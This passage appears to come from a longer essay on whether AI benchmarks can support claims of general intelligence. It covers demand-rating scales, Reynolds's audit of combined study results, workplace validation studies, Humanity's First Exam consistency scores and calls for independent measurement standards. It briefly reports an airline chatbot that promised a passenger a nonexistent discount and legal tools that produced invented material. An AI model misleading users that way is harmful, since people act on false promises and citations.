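The largest version of Llama 3.1 had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. It got 62% of the relevant questions right, but a tester could push that score below 40% by repeating the hardest questions many times. The ability would stay at 4.3, because repeating questions doesn't change the success rate at each level of difficulty. The ability also doesn't depend on which other models took the test, unlike a general factor.

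The levels in this example come from Zhou and colleagues, with names added to the scales.

| Scale | System's ability | Question's demand |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding other minds | 1 | 0 |
| Logical reasoning | 2 | 4 |
| Knowledge of natural science | 4 | 1 |
| Reasoning about quantities | 2 | 0 |

The question demands more logical reasoning than the system has, so the system will probably fail. Suppose that only the largest shortfall matters and that the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(demand − ability)). For logical reasoning this gives 1 / (1 + e²), or about 12%. Rewriting the question to lower its logical reasoning demand to level 2 would raise the chance to 50%, but teaching the system more science would make no difference.

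The researchers tested the predictor on questions it had not seen, then on whole tasks and benchmarks it had not seen. They compared it with a language model they trained to predict success from the text of each question. Each score in the table is the chance that the predictor gave a higher probability of success to a random question that a model got right than to a random question that the same model got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5.

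| New to the predictor | Demand ratings | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The ratings helped most on unfamiliar material, where a test for AGI would need them. But these results are averages over 15 models, and the advantage nearly disappeared for the strongest model, OpenAI's o1. On new benchmarks, the ratings scored 0.83 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.74 for the trained language model. For o1, the scores were about 0.71 and 0.70. The ratings still gave much more realistic probabilities for o1, which were off by an average of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 9.5 for the language model. Zhou and colleagues attribute the smaller advantage in scores to a shortage of very hard questions. This is plausible, but confirming it would require testing newer models on harder questions.

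A version of the study appeared in *Nature* in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. The ratings also showed that a set of civil-service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning required substantial levels of almost every other rated ability. Most of the benchmarks required neither an understanding of other minds nor spatial reasoning. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to choose small subsets of benchmark questions, which makes testing cheaper.

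An AGI test might be able to use a short list of demands instead of an endless list of tasks, but only if the list of demands is complete. *ADELE technical blog*, by members of the same team, explicitly assumes that all cognitive tasks draw on a moderate number of shared capabilities. The current rubrics cover only text, and none rates the ability to remember things for weeks.

Even with a complete list of demands, a tester could try only a tiny fraction of the combinations. Eighteen scales with six levels each allow 6¹⁸ combinations, or about 100 trillion, so the tester would need a reliable rule for how demands combine.

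Researchers would make real progress if they could fix the scales and then predict performance well on tasks invented afterwards, particularly by someone trying to make the predictions fail. Suppose the predictor gives a system an 80% chance of completing each of 500 such tasks. If the system completes about 400, the scales probably capture most of what makes those tasks hard. If it completes only 250, the scales leave out something important.

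### When sound results don't add up

Most arguments that AGI has arrived combine results from several studies. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that combining results can be unjustified even when each one is sound. The argument concerns *projectibility*, or whether we are entitled to extend a finding from observed cases to a particular set of unobserved ones.

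Reynolds begins with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A thing is "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Until that date, every examined emerald fits both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue", but the two claims predict different colours for emeralds first examined later.

A benchmark leaves a similar choice open. A model that passes a set of legal questions may be good at legal reasoning, or only at answering questions that come with the relevant text, or only at recognizing questions from familiar sources. Depending on which is true, we would expect different results when a lawyer asks the model for a memo on the current law, with sources. Adding more questions of the same kind to the benchmark won't show which is true.

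The problem gets worse when one study builds on another's conclusion. Suppose one study finds errors in 5% of a model's legal answers, and another finds that lawyers catch 90% of the errors in answers drafted by AI. Together, these results suggest that only 0.5% of answers will reach clients with an error. But the second study may have used a different model, whose errors were obvious. If lawyers catch only 40% of the first model's more plausible errors, 3% of answers will reach clients with an error. The true rate would then be six times the estimate, even though both studies were right about what they measured.

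Reynolds proposes auditing every point where such an argument connects two studies. The auditor checks whether the studies concern the same system, population of cases, conditions, outcome and period. Any difference needs its own evidence. The auditor also checks whether results that look independent share data or come from closely related models.

An argument for AGI in September 2026 that relied on both the proposed Navier–Stokes proof and Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores would have failed this audit, because the two results came from different systems.

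Testing a single system throughout would remove that mismatch but not solve the whole problem. Suppose a project has ten stages, and separate benchmarks show that a system gets each kind of stage right 95% of the time. If the failures are independent, the system will get all ten stages right in about 60% of projects. The figure will be higher if failures tend to occur in the same projects, and lower if the output of one stage makes the next stage harder. The separate benchmarks can't show which of these is true.

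Reynolds concedes that existing theories of validity can already accommodate all this, and claims only to have made the checks systematic. The audit identifies missing evidence but doesn't supply it. A sceptic could also use the argument to reject any claim about unobserved cases, including the claim that a licensed driver can drive in another city. But Reynolds asks only that a projection have as much support as its intended use requires. For AGI, a useful finding would be that results on separate benchmarks correctly predicted how a system did on projects that mixed them. Such studies may never cover enough mixtures, though, because a general intelligence would also have to handle those nobody thought to test.

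### Do scores predict results in use?

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of about 2,500 expert-level questions. Scores climbed quickly after it appeared online in early 2025, and by January 2026 Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest score, 38.3%. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) argues that the models had only become better at the kinds of questions the exam contains, because developers optimize for leaderboards.

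This may be right, but scores would also rise if the models had become more capable in general. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to check whether models that improved on the exam also improved at work that looks nothing like an exam. Psychologists check hiring tests in a similar way, by comparing applicants' scores with how well they later do the job.

A validation study for an AGI test could go like this:

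1. Researchers choose a varied group of AI systems, including some weak ones, and fix each system's harness.
2. They give every system the test and publish a prediction of how well it will do at work.
3. Many workplaces use the systems for several months. Chance decides which system gets which job, so that the strongest ones don't end up with the easiest work.
4. People who don't know which system did a job record whether the result was usable, what errors it contained and how long someone spent repairing it.
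5. The researchers compare the results with their predictions, and with cruder predictions based only on each system's release date.

The release date matters because newer models are better at almost everything. If a test predicts a system's performance no better than its release date does, the test provides no new information about the system. The study also needs weak systems, because if every system scores between 90% and 95%, even a good test will seem to predict very little.

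A bigger difficulty is the small number of systems. If a study of 20 systems finds a correlation of 0.6 between test scores and performance at work, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.8, so the test could be anything from nearly worthless to very useful. Several of the systems would probably come from the same company and behave alike, which would make the real uncertainty larger. Predicting performance on individual jobs would help, because each system would then provide hundreds of results instead of one. Ratings like those of Zhou and colleagues would be useful here because they apply to single tasks.

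The systems would also be out of date by the end of the study, so the result would remain useful only if the relationship between test scores and performance at work held for their successors. Researchers would therefore need to show that the relationship measured in one generation of models predicts how well the next generation does in workplaces that took no part in the first study.

Salaudeen and colleagues' 2025 validity-centred framework would give such a study a clear role. According to Reynolds, it links each measurement to the particular claim it is meant to support and distinguishes several forms of validity. It also allows for the common case where the people who rely on a score did not produce it.

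With this approach, the validity of Humanity's Last Exam has to be judged for a particular claim. A higher score may be good evidence that a model answers hard questions better than its predecessor. The claim that the model can do a chemist's job would need much more, such as evidence that the questions represent the job and that scores predict performance in more than one laboratory. The claim that it is AGI would also need evidence from many other jobs. Such a framework helps people see which evidence is missing, but researchers still have to run the studies to collect it.

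Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, doubt that a benchmark can be both general and useful for predicting real performance. Their example is a customer-service chatbot that promised an Air Canada passenger a bereavement discount that didn't exist, which the airline then had to honour. They presume the chatbot used one of OpenAI's GPT models, which had excellent results on general benchmarks. They think it unlikely that any general benchmark result could have predicted this failure.

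One failure is weak evidence on this point, because it could also happen if a test had correctly predicted a 1% error rate. Reynolds cites a stronger case, in which companies advertised that the design of their legal research tools kept invented material out of the answers, but a later study found such material in the answers to more than 17% of queries. This case is stronger because it compares a claim about performance in use with a measured rate, and the difference is large.

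Saxon and colleagues conclude that people who build a product should test it for their own purpose and stop using general scores to decide whether to deploy it. This is sensible advice for an airline, but a validation study could still find that general scores have some predictive value. The airline might reasonably use a general test to choose three candidates and its own test to choose among them.

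### Easy questions, every time

Average performance at work can hide failures that no competent person would make. In November 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind and other parts of Google released a benchmark that tests for such failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes its 544 elementary questions, which use text and pictures and cover 20 basic skills. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word.

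The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variations that change, for example, the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The researchers tested 18 models and looked at how consistently each answered across a family and when they repeated the questions.

| Measure | Five best models |
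|---|---|
| Right on a single attempt | 96–98% |
| At least one success in four, within a family | 100% |
| Four successes in four, within a family | 80.5–92.4% (average 85.8%) |

Faisal identifies the top-scoring model, at 92.4%, as GPT-6.2 Astra. Some smaller models scored far lower on the strict measure, one of them 18.6%, but they too nearly always succeeded at least once.

Random errors are enough to explain most of the drop between the first row and the last. A model that gets each answer right 97% of the time, with its errors occurring at random, gets four in a row right 0.97⁴ = 88.5% of the time. The average of 85.8% is close to this, so it is not evidence of a further weakness that doesn't show in the single-attempt score. It does suggest that the errors are spread over many families, because models that always failed the same 3% of families and always passed the rest would have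 had a strict score of 97%.

The perfect scores in the middle row support the same reading, since the best models could handle every family at least some of the time. They usually succeed at these tasks but occasionally fail. In some ways this is harder for a user to deal with than a clearly missing skill, because she can't learn which questions to avoid.

Across the models, 73% of wrong answers were on visual perception, and more time to reason helped much less there than on text. This suggests that not all of the errors are lapses of attention. A model that misreads a picture will reason from the wrong facts, however long it takes.

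The scores are a poor guide to how often models fail at easy questions in general, because the researchers looked for failures. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts and the failure would strike people as absurd. The five models included Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Models probably fail simple questions less often in ordinary use.

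Choosing questions this way also makes it harder to compare models. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that the leading models progressed significantly over the previous six months. Some of that progress may be real, but the questions target the weaknesses of models from the first half of the year. A newer model with different weaknesses would score higher on them even if it were no more reliable overall.

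The comparison with humans matters most for a claim about AGI. Kelly and colleagues chose tasks that a majority of people can complete, but that doesn't show how often one person would get four in a row right. People miscount and misread too, and someone who answered 97% of questions correctly would also get a strict score of about 88.5%. A fair comparison would give each person all four questions in a family, with the same pictures and the same chance to check their answers.

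The questions also pose a problem for demand scales. Naming the colours of a few letters demands almost nothing of a person, so researchers using a rubric written in human terms would probably rate the task close to zero and predict that a model will succeed. If a model fails, it must lack something that the rubrics don't cover. Researchers can add a scale for it only once they know about the failure.

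Google has invited the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong, in a contest that runs until 15 December. The time people need to find a new failure in contests like this could be a better measure than the score itself. If that time rose from a few minutes in 2026 to several days in 2028, it would be good evidence of progress, as long as the searchers were equally skilled and motivated. The strict scores would also have to stay high on families that people wrote after a model's release.

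There are reasons to doubt that AI systems will become as reliable as AGI seems to require. Developers can train on every failure the public reports, which would raise scores on those kinds of question but might not improve performance on many others. The exam also consists of single questions answered without tools, while much real work takes many steps, and even rare errors add up, as in the ten-stage project. Agents that notice and correct their own errors can prevent much of this buildup, so a study of how agents recover from mistakes would be as useful as another study of how often they make them.

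### Instruments, standards and access

So far, the same people have mostly built the models, invented the tests and reported the results. Saxon and colleagues compare this to the early days of microscopy. Galileo built one of the first telescopes, then found that he could examine small objects by turning it around. For centuries afterwards, scientists made many of their own instruments. Eventually, making them required so much skill that specialists took over.

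Saxon and colleagues want a similar profession for AI, which they call *model metrology*, after the science of measurement. They argue that AI researchers have little incentive to design benchmarks well, because academics want citations and companies want to show that their latest product is the best. A carefully designed benchmark takes much more work than a fashionable one but has no more influence in the short run.

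The proposed benchmarks have a narrow purpose, generate new cases each time, and are easy for users to adapt. To test a chatbot, an airline could write down its refund rules and have a language model play difficult customers, such as a child playing a prank or a stranded traveller in a panic. A program would then check the chatbot's replies against the rules. Memorizing old conversations would not help the chatbot much, and nobody would have to think of every case in advance. But the simulated customers need testing too, since swapping one for another can change the results.

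Such a profession could use tools like demand ratings and Reynolds's audit. It would also need shared standards, which no single research group can impose. In the United States, the obvious body to develop them is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which maintains the country's measurement standards. In its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, NIST asks organizations to measure the risks of their AI systems, but the guide doesn't define a unit of general capability or a reference test for it.

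NIST's work for other industries suggests what is missing. NIST sells jars of peanut butter whose contents its chemists have measured very carefully. A food laboratory can analyse the same peanut butter, and if its figure for fat differs from NIST's, something is wrong with its equipment or method.

The equivalent for AI could be a reference model that never changes. Suppose a new system scores 62 at one laboratory and 70 at another. If the reference model scores 40 at the first laboratory and 48 at the second, the eight-point difference probably comes from the laboratories rather than the new system. The correction is less reliable if the second laboratory's harness suits one of the two models better, so the laboratories would need several reference models of different kinds.

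Laboratories also need access to the systems they test and to information about them. To repeat a result, they must be able to run exactly the same version of a system many times with the same settings. To judge whether practice explains the result, they need to know something about the training data. Companies control this access, which is why METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol relied partly on OpenAI's own scores.

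Humanity's First Exam has a similar weakness, since Google wrote the questions, ran the tests and makes some of the models tested. A rival's model scored highest, which is mildly reassuring. But only about 20% of the questions are public, so outsiders can't check the rest for mistakes.

If several independent laboratories tested the same frozen system and their results agreed within a margin they had announced beforehand, that would be a considerable advance. The advance would be greater if the developer's own published score also fell within that margin. Neither result requires a new theory of intelligence, so both seem more achievable than a complete list of cognitive demands. The main obstacle is that companies have little commercial reason to give outsiders the access these tests would need.

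Saxon and colleagues would not expect any of this to lead to a test for AGI. They think the field should abandon general metrics for decisions about deployment. They illustrate the point with the cleaner wrasse, a reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish. In one experiment, the wrasse had to learn to eat its food in a particular order, because one portion would disappear if left until later. It learned faster than chimpanzees, orangutans and a researcher's four-year-old daughter. The wrasse faces a similar problem every day, when some larger fish will wait to be cleaned and others will swim away.

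This is a good argument against judging intelligence by a single puzzle, but a weaker one against measuring generality. The girl could do thousands of things that the fish couldn't, and a test with enough different puzzles would have shown it. Metrologists could make sure that two laboratories gave her the same score, but they would need a theory of what the puzzles had in common to predict how she would do on a new one.
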